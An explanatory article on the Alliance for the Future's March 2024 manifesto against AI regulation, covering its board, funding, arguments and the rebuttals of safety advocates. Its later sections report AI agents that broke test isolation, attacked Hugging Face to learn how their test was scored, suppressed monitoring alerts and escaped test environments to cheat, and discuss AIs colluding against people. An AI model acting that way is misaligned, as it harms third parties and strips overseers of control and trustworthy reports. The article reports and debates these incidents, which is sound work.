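# The Alliance for the Future's founding manifesto of March 2024

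## The group, its backers and the launch

*The Alliance for the Future Manifesto* is the founding statement of the Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a Washington nonprofit launched in March 2024 to oppose what it called "escalating panic" about artificial intelligence. In it, the group asks lawmakers to punish people who do harm with AI rather than regulate the technology itself. The group opposes licensing AI developers and creating new agencies to supervise them, and it wants government to encourage open-source development. The manifesto ends with an appeal for donations.

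### The quarrel AFTF joined

The public dispute was about a year old by then. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were themselves building the technology.

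People and groups who want rules or restraint because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are usually called safety advocates. Their opponents call them "doomers", a pejorative term for people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term fits some safety advocates badly, since a person can think extinction is quite unlikely and still want rules.

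In the same month as the one-sentence statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license frontier models, the most capable and expensive AI models of their time. Critics saw this as a market leader seeking regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep competitors out.

A licence is also a form of model-level regulation, which puts duties on the developer of an AI model before any harm has occurred. Use-based regulation instead punishes the harmful act, such as fraud, whatever tool the fraudster used. Much of the disagreement between AFTF and safety advocates is about whether use-based law is enough on its own.

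President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 took a modest step towards model-level rules. Companies training a model above a very high threshold of computing power had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests, but the order did not require anyone to get a licence. It also started a federal consultation on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter them. The manifesto calls this open source, although strict definitions of that term require more than the parameters. The AI Alliance, an industry and university group, explained in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment* that officials wanted views on the risks and benefits of such models and on possible policies. The consultation was still open in March 2024, when AFTF launched with a manifesto that defends at length the freedom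 to publish model weights.

Two weeks before Biden's order, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In it he argued that technology drives nearly all human progress and that slowing AI down will cost lives. He listed existential risk among the ideas he regards as the enemy, and named an anonymous X account, Based Beff Jezos, among his "patron saints".

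That account was the best-known voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technological progress, above all in AI, to go as fast as possible. The name is a jab at effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that produced many safety advocates. Much of e/acc consists of jokes and slogans, but it has an underlying philosophy, borrowed loosely from physics, that life and civilisation tend to capture ever more energy and that people ought to help them do so. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with an AI hardware company, ran the Beff Jezos account. Three months later Verdon was on AFTF's board.

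### The people

Brian Chau founded AFTF and became its executive director. A biography at The Federalist, a conservative magazine, credits him with a background in pure mathematics, international awards in computer science and past work as a machine learning engineer. He also wrote a newsletter, From the New World, and hosted its podcast. He was not well known in Washington. A commenter on *AI 55 Keep Clauding Along*, a news round-up on the forum LessWrong, had never heard of him, looked up the newsletter and quoted a line about a "coming era of machine god worship". The commenter wondered how much leverage such a group could get.

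The other names come from Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page as of March 2026. Perry Metzger, the chairman, is a computer scientist and consultant who runs an unannounced AI start-up. Jon Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. His background includes national security and defence technology. Verdon founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware, and started TensorFlow Quantum, a software project for machine learning on quantum computers, during his doctorate at the University of Waterloo.

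Two of the three board members run small AI companies of their own. That fits the manifesto's claim to be the voice of "ordinary users, builders, and founders", at least for builders and founders. It also gave the board something to lose from heavy regulation. A founder with a handful of engineers has good reason to fear compliance costs that would be minor for Google, and that fear can be both sincere and self-interested. Nobody on the list holds a post at one of the large laboratories.

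### Who paid

The manifesto describes AFTF as a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation under the US tax code. Such a group may lobby without limit for its cause, and it may take part in election campaigns as long as this is not its main activity. An ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), faces limits on lobbying and must stay out of elections. Unlike gifts to a charity, gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible.

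The Alliance does not have to name its donors. A 501(c)(4) can accept unlimited donations without disclosing who gave them, as FactCheck.org explains in *American Future Fund* (2014), its profile of an unrelated conservative group. Since 2020, these organisations have not had to routinely report donors' names to the tax authorities either. The same disclosure rules cover newer and much richer groups in AI politics. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* describes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that spent more than half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit supporters. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies or their executives gave to it directly.

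The public can normally see such a group's total income and spending in its annual tax return. ProPublica's *American Federation For Children Inc* page, for example, shows that this social welfare group, which has no link to AI, took in $11.1 million in 2023 and spent $11 million. No comparable return for AFTF has turned up. One would show how much the group raised and spent, but probably not who its donors were.

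There is no evidence on who funded AFTF. The manifesto quotes Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, but it could do so without their permission or financial support. Thiel's line, a warning against assuming that technology will automatically bring freedom, comes from his 2009 essay, written some fifteen years before AFTF existed. Any of the three might have given money, but nothing in the manifesto indicates that they did.

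AFTF's silence about its funding is a little awkward, because its manifesto criticises the other side's money. It warns of a "well-funded opposition" with billions of dollars behind it and connections in several capitals. The claim had some basis. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) described how a Politico colleague, Brendan Bordelon, had traced the influence of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on Biden's executive order, and how RAND had cultivated ties to a network backed by tech money. The network's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, which had given tens of millions of dollars to RAND and other think tanks for work on AI and biosecurity. It also put about $3 million into a fellowship programme that placed people in Washington policy jobs. But reporters could add up these grants largely because Open Philanthropy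 publishes most of them, and no comparable information is available for AFTF.

### The launch

AFTF launched with a long article on X, and Chau published the same manifesto in his newsletter. The launch took place between the start of March 2024 and the 18th, though the exact day is uncertain. The manifesto quotes a report on Google's Gemini model that the news site Pirate Wires ran at the start of that month, and the notes to Hanania's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024), a podcast episode of 18 March, describe the group as already existing and link to the manifesto.

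Another new lobby group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, launched on 6 March, within a month of AFTF, with the opposite message. It argued that Washington already knows how to regulate AI because it can borrow templates from finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy, Axios' *AI+* (2024) reported. AFTF used nuclear regulation as its main example of what to avoid.

The first substantial press coverage came about a week after the launch, when Politico interviewed Chau. Politico's introduction noted that many nonprofits now worked on AI policy, but only AFTF had Based Beff Jezos on its board. The first question was whether AFTF was, as a friend of the interviewer had put it, "an effective accelerationist nonprofit".

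Chau came close to saying no. He answered that e/acc was more than a set of policy positions and had views on the meaning of life and humanity's place in the cosmos, while he was "more of a practical person" running a more practical organisation. He bore the movement no ill will, but its scope was a lot bigger than AFTF's.

The distinction holds in the text of the manifesto, which never mentions e/acc and contains no physics or talk of cosmic destiny. It is conventional enough that a Republican congressional aide could comfortably share it with colleagues. Most of it is an American free-market case against new regulation, with passages on national security and free speech and a section addressed to conservatives who worry about automation.

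Directors govern a nonprofit, so it matters that Verdon held one of AFTF's three board seats, even though Chau was distancing himself from e/acc, the movement Verdon founded. *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, an investigation Transformer published during AFTF's later campaign in California, called the group "closely linked" to e/acc because of Verdon's seat. It added that Verdon has described himself as indifferent to the idea of human extinction. The word "practical" in Chau's reply is not enough to reassure someone who fears extinction. Chau's own readers also seem to have read the manifesto as accelerationist. One of them commented "Time to accelerate" under it.

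In the rest of the interview, Chau was somewhat milder than his manifesto. He said he would support, or at least not oppose, new laws that targeted bad actors and barely affected ordinary users. He declined to say which kind of openness counts as real open source, and called any company's contribution to the open-source community a net gain. He was firmer on model weights, saying experts had told him that the First Amendment would probably protect their publication and that he would oppose any ban even if the courts decided otherwise. Politico also asked whether AI would get its own super PACs, campaign funds that can raise and spend without limit, as the cryptocurrency industry had. Chau predicted only that AI's political coalition would be broader than crypto's, because people could see AI at work in their own lives. AI super PACs did later form, including Leading the Future, the network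 to which Build American AI belongs.

Chau spoke at greater length on podcasts, where the hosts were mostly friendly. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, hosted him for 72 minutes on the podcast of the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology (CSPI). They discussed why Chau is not very worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and how regulation might stop AI as he thinks it stopped nuclear power. Chau complained that many people who write about AI risk reason from bad analogies and know little about the technology. The episode notes included a link for donations to the group.

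In late April, Upstream released *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* (2024), a conversation with Nathan Labenz, who hosts another AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. They discussed Chau's effort to influence policy in Washington, and the show notes linked to his article on AFTF's site about the pace of progress in AI research. In under two months, Chau had gone from a newsletter writer with a new organization to someone the AI press sought out for the anti-regulation view.

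### Who runs it now

Chau no longer runs AFTF. The page that names Metzger, Askonas and Verdon as the board lists him under "Alumni" as former executive director. It gives no date or reason for his departure and names no successor.

Two documents together suggest that Chau had left the group, or was leaving, by the early summer of 2025. On 28 May the Alliance for the Future (2025) wrote to Senate leaders in favour of a pause on new state AI laws, and Metzger signed the letter as chairman, where one might have expected the executive director to sign. A week later a magazine published Chau's *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (2025), with an author's note that described him as the founder of a "stealth AI startup" and did not mention AFTF. Neither document is conclusive, since chairmen do sign letters and author's notes can leave out affiliations. It is not known why he left.

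The public face since then has been Neil Siefring, a senior fellow who used to be a senior staffer in the House of Representatives. Siefring signed for AFTF on Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) in January, and again in March on a letter to Congress that Independent Women (2026) published. The only other person on the page is Van Lindberg, a lawyer who specialises in software and intellectual property and holds the title of distinguished scholar. (The Alliance for a Better Future, which introduced itself in *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) the day before that March letter, is a separate organisation and campaigns for AI safeguards.)

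The group's vocabulary has also changed. In 2024 Chau kept his distance from the accelerationists, but by March 2026 the group had a statement of principles titled *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*. Its content is more moderate than its title. It puts the dignity of the individual "squarely at the center" and accepts "sensible guardrails" against misuse, added as problems arise. Verdon, who became known for urging acceleration without such qualifications, is still on the board.

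## What the manifesto argues

The first half of the manifesto makes a single argument, which starts with American decline and concludes that lawmakers should punish people who misuse AI and leave the technology alone. The second half adds separate arguments about defence, free speech, open source and work, which seem to be meant for different readers. Someone could reject the part about office jobs, for example, and still accept the main argument. In March 2026, Alliance for the Future still introduced itself on its website with the manifesto's opening sentences, which describe the group as "new".

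### Stagnation and the crackdown

Alliance for the Future begins with the economy. It argues that stagnation has for decades been "the root cause of our greatest national problems", by which it means that ordinary people have lost the American dream and politics has become spiteful and zero-sum. The manifesto does not explain how stagnation sours politics, but one explanation is that when growth slows, people gain mainly at someone else's expense, and they vote accordingly. The diagnosis was familiar by 2024, since the economist Tyler Cowen had popularised a version of it in *The Great Stagnation* in 2011.

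The manifesto argues that AI can restart growth. It does not forecast by how much, but it lists things government could do with the technology: modernise public services, defend against cyberattacks, gather more detailed public feedback, make scientific discoveries and approve infrastructure faster. Chau himself was most hopeful about software development and biotech, according to the notes to his podcast with Hanania.

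AFTF insists that progress is "far from a done deal". Its case for lobbying depends on this claim, because nobody would need to lobby for AI if it were bound to deliver all these benefits anyway. The manifesto says that AI is still in research and development and that industry has only begun to adopt it. It uses the quotation from Thiel to argue that technology has no momentum of its own, so politics can stop it.

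The Alliance for the Future (AFTF) thinks politics might well stop a new technology. "Every age has its techno-nihilists", it writes, and people once wanted to stop electricity, cars, aeroplanes, vaccines and computers. They failed, but authoritarian governments ban dozens of technologies that people elsewhere value, and even in the United States, AFTF says, nuclear energy is "banned as a policy choice". Nuclear energy is not literally banned there, since American reactors produce nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. A stronger version of the claim is that utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the late 1970s, as safety rules multiplied and costs climbed, and that decades of later effort have barely restarted construction.

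AFTF fears the same for AI. It warns that a crackdown becomes "much harder to undo" once it begins, so supporters of the technology have to fight before it starts. That explains the group's urgency at its launch, when Congress had not passed a law restricting AI models and was not close to doing so.

### The proposals it attacks

According to AFTF, "highly-motivated, well-funded activists" want "dystopian measures" to slow or stop AI. The manifesto lists their proposals, but the exact contents of that list are uncertain. AFTF names no organisation in the surrounding text, saying only that the ideas sound absurd but come from established research centres, universities and think tanks.

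Chau's objections are clearer in his newsletter, From the New World, where he attacked one safety paper as a call for "totalitarian crackdowns" and for uniting all companies through regulatory capture. That description is Chau's parody of the paper, so it is a poor guide to its proposals.

Chau's complaint about a second paper, in From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, is more specific. He wrote that the paper described in detail how much surveillance of engineers and researchers it would take to restrict software or published models, and that the paper itself called the measures extreme. The article's title presumably refers to the underlying problem. A government can track the advanced chips used to train large models fairly easily because only a few firms make them, but to restrict software, which anyone can copy, it has to watch people. In the same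 article, Chau defended compromise with effective altruists, a friendlier position than the manifesto's.

A white paper from July 2023 is another possible target. It introduced the term "frontier" AI and discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Some of its authors wrote in Lawfare that they had produced it with experts from "academia, think tanks, and industry", which is close to how AFTF describes its opponents. The similarity suggests that AFTF may have meant this paper, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

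Proposals to restrict open-weight models were also circulating. Best of AI's *Many AI safety orgs have tried to criminalize currently existing open-source AI* summarises a January 2024 blog post that accused the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy, among others, of backing such rules. The post's main charge was that the rules would have made it a crime to publish models that already existed. It also warned that they could give a few companies a monopoly on large language models, and urged open-source supporters to organise. Two months later, AFTF set out to do much the same, though no evidence connects it to the post.

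Such proposals were less prominent by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes most safety organisations as quietly neutral on open weights. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but they treated this as collateral damage rather than the goal.

### AI as a process

AFTF's central claim about AI is that nobody can regulate it like nuclear reactors, which a regulator can count, inspect and shut down. AFTF argues that AI is "a process, not an object", and so belongs with equations, programming languages and speech rather than with oil and shovels. In this view, AI is a set of statistical methods that turn information and energy into an output, such as an image or an email. The methods range from the simplest, which a single engineer could write in one night, to the models behind ChatGPT, which AFTF describes as "billion-dollar".

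AFTF argues that if AI is a set of statistical methods, then a rule about AI is a rule about those methods, wherever anyone uses them. It predicts that nearly every company will use them within decades. A government that wanted to license AI would therefore have to send officials into nearly all of them to decide what software the staff may download and which formulas they may write down. AFTF calls this "completely infeasible". It borrows a line from James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, who compared a department for AI to a department for managing the economy.

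Chau gave Politico a more careful version of the argument, saying he preferred the term "machine learning" to "AI" and comparing the process to repeatedly doing statistics or economics research. He worried that lawmakers would write a law with ChatGPT in mind and end up covering logistics and data analysis as well. Those uses matter a great deal to the economy, but few people notice them.

This version is easier to defend because it relies only on the fact that legal definitions often cover more than their drafters intended. Whether the argument applies to a law that covers only the very largest models became a central question in the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that AFTF opposed later in 2024.

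### Punishing the act

AFTF accepts that people will use AI to do harm, and gives child pornography, identity theft and fraud as examples. It says that people could have raised the same worry about the printing press, electricity, cars and the internet. It argues that societies have always dealt with such harm by banning "the negative action, not the technology itself", so the public's existing protections still apply when criminals use AI.

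AFTF's first analogy is with C++, a widely used programming language. If someone writes a C++ program to hack or defraud another person, the law punishes the programmer, not every other C++ programmer or the language's inventors. Likewise, the law punishes an email scammer, not the mail server or the designers of the email protocol. On this analogy, an AI developer has built a general tool that somebody else has chosen to misuse.

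The manifesto's argument is moral as well as practical. AFTF calls the alternative "collective punishment" and says that American justice punishes culpable individuals, not groups. On this view, a licensing scheme is unfair even if it works, because it burdens many people who have done nothing wrong in order to stop a few who might.

When Politico asked Chau whether existing law already had the tools to prevent harm from AI, he did not quite say yes. He said he looked at it "from a cost-benefit perspective", and that it was not worth harming the vast majority of innocent users to catch the bad actors. He is willing to accept narrowly targeted new laws on the same basis.

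Chau's cost-benefit test is more flexible than the manifesto's principle against collective punishment, which, if applied strictly, rules out burdens on innocent developers however great the danger. Someone who thought the danger was big enough could accept Chau's test and support licensing.

### New agencies and licences

AFTF says it opposes "all forms of regulatory capture", which it defines as setting up new agencies, organisations and licensing schemes to lock out competitors. It says history is full of "legacy players" that tried to regulate newer rivals out of existence.

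The manifesto does not explain how this happens. The usual explanation is that compliance costs burden small firms most, and that a large company can spare staff to advise the regulator on draft rules. Chau made a related complaint in From the New World, warning of double standards that prop up legacy companies and hurt smaller start-ups.

AFTF can speak for the AI industry while opposing the kind of licence that Altman had requested because it promises to seek terms beneficial to "the AI industry at large, not just to a few companies". It also says it believes in regulation "with a scalpel, not a hammer", but the manifesto gives no example of a new restriction that the group would welcome.

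### National security

On defence, AFTF argues that a country cannot be secure without technological supremacy, and that America is never more than a decade away from losing it. It also argues that military strength grows out of civilian industry, because the transmitters, wires, chips and batteries in a phone differ little from those in a remote-controlled bomb. In its view, the armed forces also benefit from what civilians learn in private companies, including technical knowledge and ways of organising production. AFTF credits victory in the Second World War and the Cold War to speeding up such technologies rather than restricting them. It concludes that limits on "dual-use" AI models will cost "not just dollars, but American lives".

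Biden's executive order on AI used "dual-use foundation model" as its legal term for the powerful models it wanted developers to report. AFTF replies that almost every important technology has both military and civilian uses, so the label is no reason to restrict AI. In return, the group asks companies to accept a civic responsibility to protect their fellow citizens.

### Free speech

AFTF calls AI "the free speech issue of the decade" and cites Google's Gemini as its example. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races, and Google suspended the tool's ability to generate images of people. Many critics blamed the company's politics, while AFTF blames government policy as well.

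The manifesto offers two pieces of evidence. The first is the Pirate Wires report, in which a person close to Gemini's safety work said the team spent "probably half" of its engineering hours on diversity. The second is a sentence in Google's technical paper on Gemini that mentions Biden's order, which AFTF says motivated Google's content policies. In that sentence, Google says only that it chose outside groups for their expertise in a range of areas, including those set out in the order and two other documents.

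AFTF argues that the stakes are higher than they were with social media. It expects almost all social media to use AI, so speech there will depend on what the models allow. It also expects AI to spread through scientific research, manufacturing and logistics, where social media never mattered much. AFTF wants to keep development open to competitors, stop officials from using existing laws against "heterodox" AI companies, and oppose any law that would let the executive branch censor.

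Chau took the speech argument further with Politico, saying he was more confident that the First Amendment protects the code and data of open-source models than that it protects their weights. A federal appeals court had already held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. One reason to doubt that it also protects weights is that they are numbers produced by training, which no one writes and no one can read like a program. Chau expected some First Amendment lawsuits if governments tried to regulate open source.

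### Open source

AFTF's case for open source is mostly about cost. It puts the hardware cost of training a model like Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, in the tens of millions of dollars. Other people can then adapt the trained model for many purposes at far lower cost. If every company keeps its model secret, each has to pay for training again, which AFTF calls "double-spending". Publishing models also lets talented engineers take part if they have neither money of their own nor a job at a large laboratory.

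AFTF adds that outsiders who can inspect software will find and fix its security problems more easily. It ends with an argument about power, quoting LeCun's warning that AI systems will become the repository of all human knowledge and should not be controlled by a handful of companies on the American West Coast. LeCun compared this with the need for a diverse press.

AFTF wants the government to do more to support open-source AI. It calls for "proactively funding open-source organizations" and for incentives that would lead existing AI companies to publish their models. The otherwise free-market manifesto therefore includes a request for subsidies, but AFTF does not say how large they should be or who should pay.

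### Work

The section on jobs addresses conservatives directly. Near the end of the section, the text switches from "we" to "I", presumably because Chau wrote it. He begins by conceding that over the past twenty years manufacturing has declined and office work has grown rapidly, and that many people miss physical work so much that they try to replace it with "weightlifting and supplements". He grants that this record gives conservatives reason to expect AI to destroy more of the jobs that give life meaning.

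Chau answers that the last twenty years are the anomaly in a longer history. The factory jobs that conservatives miss were themselves products of new technology, and they replaced worse work, such as deadly and badly paid mining. The single-income family of the 1950s was missing both thirty years earlier and thirty years later. It depended on cheap new houses, modern manufacturing and cars that made suburbs possible.

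He then argues that AI will return to the older pattern, because language models are best at routine paperwork. He says they will take over tax filings, human-resources compliance and call centres, the "soulless corporate busywork" that conservatives already dislike, and promises that what remains will be "more vitally human".

### What the manifesto leaves out

Every harm AFTF names is something one person does to another with a tool. The manifesto never discusses human extinction, loss of control over AI systems or alignment, although these concerns lay behind much of the "panic" it opposes. It comes closest in the passage on open source, where it remarks that public scrutiny helps prevent "unintended behavior". It calls its opponents "techno-nihilists", "techno-pessimists" and "fearmongers", but does not use the word "doomer". It also does not mention that Hinton and Bengio were among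 those worried about AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, criticized the manifesto in *AI 55 Keep Clauding Along*. He wrote that Chau was worried only that other people were worried, and that the manifesto did not address any argument against its positions, but he found the manifesto less unfair than he had expected.

Chau answered the extinction argument outside the manifesto. The notes to the podcast with Hanania link to Chau's work on diminishing returns in machine learning, the idea that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. In *From the New World*, Chau predicted that some readers would defend a crackdown by saying that everyone would otherwise die. He wrote that he had already heard this reply in person, and he directed readers to his arguments against it.

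So he knew the objection well but left it out of the document he wrote for Washington. That may have been a sensible tactic, since a congressional aide who has never thought about extinction does not need a rebuttal. But the omission leaves the main argument without a premise it needs, because punishing the culprit is enough only if AI disasters will have a culprit and enough of society survives to carry out the punishment.

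## Where safety advocates disagree

Most safety advocates agree with AFTF that fraud should be a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. They object that some of the harms they fear involve no fraudster, and that others could not be remedied in court.

### Is punishing misuse enough?

Suppose that money disappears from thousands of accounts at a bank. In the simplest case, a criminal has used a chatbot to write emails in the bank's name, and customers have replied with their passwords. AFTF's comparison with email fits this case well. The criminal has committed fraud, and the chatbot's developer is about as much to blame as the designers of the email protocol. Licensing frontier models would not help much, because far weaker models can write a plausible email. AI does let one swindler reach more victims, but that is an argument for more police, which is a use-based policy.

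In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to override state AI laws. They argued that states must be free both to apply their existing laws and to write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

If a developer publishes a model's weights, and a year later a stranger strips out the safeguards and uses the model to break into a bank's servers, the stranger is still a criminal. But the developer no longer seems much like the designers of email, because a developer can test how well a model hacks before releasing it and cannot take the weights back afterwards.

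The bank might be able to sue the developer, but American courts often hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the link between someone's carelessness and the damage unless the crime was foreseeable, and lawyers could argue about foreseeability for years. Even if the rule of liability were clear, nobody could collect more than the developer owns. A start-up worth $10 million has little more reason to fear causing $10 billion of damage than $10 million, since either would bankrupt it. And if the model helped someone start an epidemic, money would not repair the harm. That is why safety advocates want developers to test and secure the most dangerous models before anyone gets hurt.

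AFTF's side has a decent answer. If developers are held responsible for what strangers do with published software, the prudent ones will publish nothing, and small companies that build on open models will lose them. The attacker might have succeeded with another model or with ordinary hacking tools. The bank's engineers can also use the same model to find the weak points first. This answer is strong if the model only saved a competent hacker an afternoon, but weak if it let a novice do what only a government team could do before.

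In a final version, nobody wants to rob the bank. A company gives an ordinary job to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and they break in because something on the bank's servers would help them finish.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, and their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

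A prosecutor would find no person who misused the tool. The comparison with C++ does not help, because a C++ program carries out the instructions its author wrote, and nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two general kinds of law, neither written for AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

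OpenAI replied that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm they say ChatGPT did to users. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law nonprofit has also sued over the Hugging Face break-in.

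These cases are good evidence for AFTF's general position, though not for its analogies. They didn't require a licensing agency, and they show that a state can use old law against a developer even when no human ordered the harm. But a lawsuit can fail, and this is a fairly easy case because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. If a customer had run them, the customer and OpenAI could have blamed each other.

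The penalties also look small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total a little over $400,000, roughly what METR estimates it used in computing credits to study the break-in. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure, and California also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

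California's request that a court order OpenAI to change its practices matters more than the money. If the court agrees, it would impose something close to model-level regulation, but on one company and after the event. A developer might reasonably prefer to know the rules beforehand.

Punishing harm after the fact also depends on somebody finding out about it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. It also cites OpenAI's report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, so even a developer may not know everything its agents have done. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, within limits that OpenAI set, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A duty to report serious incidents would make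 outsiders less dependent on a company's goodwill. This would be model-level regulation, since it would bind developers who have harmed nobody, but the term "collective punishment" would describe it poorly.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, makes a better case for waiting than the manifesto does. He thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons research is a real threat. But he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people are supposed to have an impulse first and the government is supposed to respond to it.

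The Hugging Face break-in fits Ball's picture quite well. The agents got into five customer datasets, OpenAI tightened its test environments and added monitoring, and a state went to court. Ball's approach works as long as small incidents come before large ones and people learn from them. Mowshowitz doubted that people would learn. In *AI #55*, the round-up in which he criticised the manifesto, he predicted that after the first AI disasters people would say they could have prevented them, and then carry on as before.

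### How likely is a catastrophe?

Chau is calm mainly because he expects AI development to slow down. He made this argument soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, in *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*. He also posted it for effective altruists, telling them that they generally overestimated how fast AI would develop.

The essay is about hardware. Chau argues that AI has improved mostly through parallelisation, or doing many calculations at the same time. Researchers moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to chips made for machine learning, and engineers wrote low-level instructions by hand to suit them. These steps brought large gains by removing large inefficiencies, but each inefficiency can be removed only once. Chau compares the old arrangement to a nuclear power station that uses all its output to power a giant flashlight, which shines on solar panels that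 supply the public.

Chau adds that money will run short. He cites an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, that training a trillion-parameter model would cost about $300 million. Training one ten times larger would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years, even on a million of the leading chips of the day. Chau concludes that progress follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end, and that it was already slowing or about to slow. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, at under 5%.

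This argument gives a reason to think that nobody will build a very capable system soon, but no reason to think that such a system would do what people intend. On the CSPI podcast, Hanania and Chau also discussed the value of continuing to work on alignment, so Chau's lack of worry doesn't necessarily mean he thinks the research is pointless.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered an argument like Chau's in a November 2024 comment on Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. Gwern wrote that returns in AI have always diminished, and that developers had measured how fast and used the resulting power laws to plan their models. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing cuts a model's prediction error by roughly the same percentage. Each extra dollar therefore improves the model less than the one before, but a developer who keeps multiplying the budget keeps getting a better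 model. Chau was right that returns diminish, but this does not imply that progress is about to stop.

AI progress did not stop. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* on the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. Chau allowed ten years for the methods behind AI progress to stagnate, so some of that time is left. But he was wrong that a general slowdown had begun or was close, and without one his 5% has little support.

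Faster progress does not make AI hostile or careless, and the evidence on whether AI has these traits is mixed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so one company's sloppiness cannot explain them all. But cheating on a test is very different from trying to seize power, and a sceptic can fairly say that the damage so far has been modest.

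Some optimists do not rely on a slowdown. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued in an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz that a world with many AIs would be safer, because each would want the rule of law to protect it from the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, replied that humans have a rule of law too, and it did not protect the dodo. He expects AIs much smarter than people to agree on rules that protect one another and leave people out. The July break-in slightly supports Yudkowsky's view, since hundreds of agents cooperated when they might have kept one another in check. But those agents were all trying to beat the same test, and agents working for rival owners would have less in common.

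People can apply Chau's cost-benefit test without settling any of this. In March 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave a 10% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage by 2032. Mowshowitz thought that was low. Counting only the money, that is an expected loss of $20 billion, so a rule that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth about $2 billion over eight years. If the same rule reduced America's roughly $30 trillion annual output by 0.01%, it would cost about $24 billion over the same period, and AFTF would easily win the argument.

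The figures are crude, but they show where the two sides disagree. For a disaster of that size, the result depends mostly on how much the rules slow growth, the subject AFTF emphasises most. Anyone who gives extinction even a one percent chance will get a very different answer, because everyone alive could die. AFTF needs to show that the chance is far below one percent, and Chau's best argument for that was the slowdown.

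### Open weights

Safety advocates who oppose publishing the weights of powerful models do so mainly because nobody can undo a release. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can repair the model or switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot repair or switch off their copies, and anyone with modest skill can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

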